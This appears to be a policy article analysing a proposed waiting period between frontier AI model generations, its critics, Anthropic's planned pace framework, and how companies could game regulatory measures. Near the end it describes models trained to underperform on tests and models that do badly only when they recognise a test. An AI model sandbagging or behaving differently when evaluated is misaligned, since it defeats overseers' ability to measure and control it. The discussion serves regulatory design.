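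The proposed speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The great advantage of a waiting period is that a regulator could enforce it with dates and usage logs, without calculating an acceleration factor.

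The waiting period limits how many rounds of self-improvement fit into a year. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six rounds a year, with each model helping to build the next, and a 90-day wait would allow about four. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26. The wait would prevent the extreme case in which each round takes half as long as the one before, until new models arrive every few days.

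The waiting period would not limit how much each round achieves. With six rounds a year, a developer would gain 30 index points if each round added 5, or 60 if each added 10. A gain of 60 points a year would be about four times the industry's recent pace. Researchers could also keep using older models during the wait. The waiting period is therefore better at preventing runaway progress than at slowing steady progress.

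Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think the proposal is too weak and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the proposal gives regulators too much power. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also fears that leading companies would write the rules to keep out smaller ones.

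Le Pogam's worry about officials is reasonable, but Congress could limit their power. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire, require written reasons and be open to challenge in court. A waiting period could have the same protections. Whether his worry about competition applies depends on which companies the law covers. A spending threshold would exempt small companies, possibly including one with a very capable model.

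thezvi supports risk assessments and audits but doubts that they would have any teeth. He doesn't know how lawmakers could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game. This is probably the most serious objection, because a company could satisfy every reporting duty with a long document that avoids the important question. Embedded evaluators could partly solve the problem if the law let them choose which questions to investigate.

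Amodei has said that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Competition law could make it risky for developers to agree on a speed limit among themselves. A company that slows down alone also gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay.

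### Anthropic's planned framework

Anthropic has promised to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it hasn't. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company set this date in a roadmap of 19 October. The roadmap also set a target of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Unlike Anthropic's promised speed analysis, both documents have dates that outsiders can check.

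The framework would be most useful if it named a scale, a baseline and a pace at which Anthropic would slow down. If Anthropic adds these commitments to the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could penalise the company for breaking them. Anthropic could change or abandon them more freely if they appear only in a separate policy document.

### What a regulator would measure, and how a company could game it

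| What the regulator measures | How a company could game it | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of every frontier model | Give the model too little computing time, or train it to do badly on the tests | The regulator runs its own secret tests |
| The date on which a model is finished | Keep training, so that no model is ever officially finished | Start the clock when training passes a fixed amount of compute, and restart it after each large improvement |
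| The earlier pace of progress | Add a strong old model to the records, so that the baseline looks faster | Fix the list of old models before the law takes effect |
| Use of a new model in research | Have it write training data or research plans that an older model then uses | Restrict the new model's output as well as the model |
| Whether the law covers a model | Keep its training just below the compute threshold | Cover models by ability as well as by compute |

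Test scores would need the most care. Developers now want high scores to attract customers and investors, but under a speed limit they might want low scores for their internal models, and it is much easier to make a good model do badly than to make a bad model do well. A model might also do badly only when it recognises a test. METR reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because a test environment looks fake. A regulator could compare the scores with the model's real work inside the company, since a model that fails a coding test but writes most of the company's code can probably code better than its score suggests.

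A measure can also become outdated without any cheating, as with the compute threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a developer could build an equally capable model a year later with about 3.3 × 10^25 calculations and fall outside the bill. The July text lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it.
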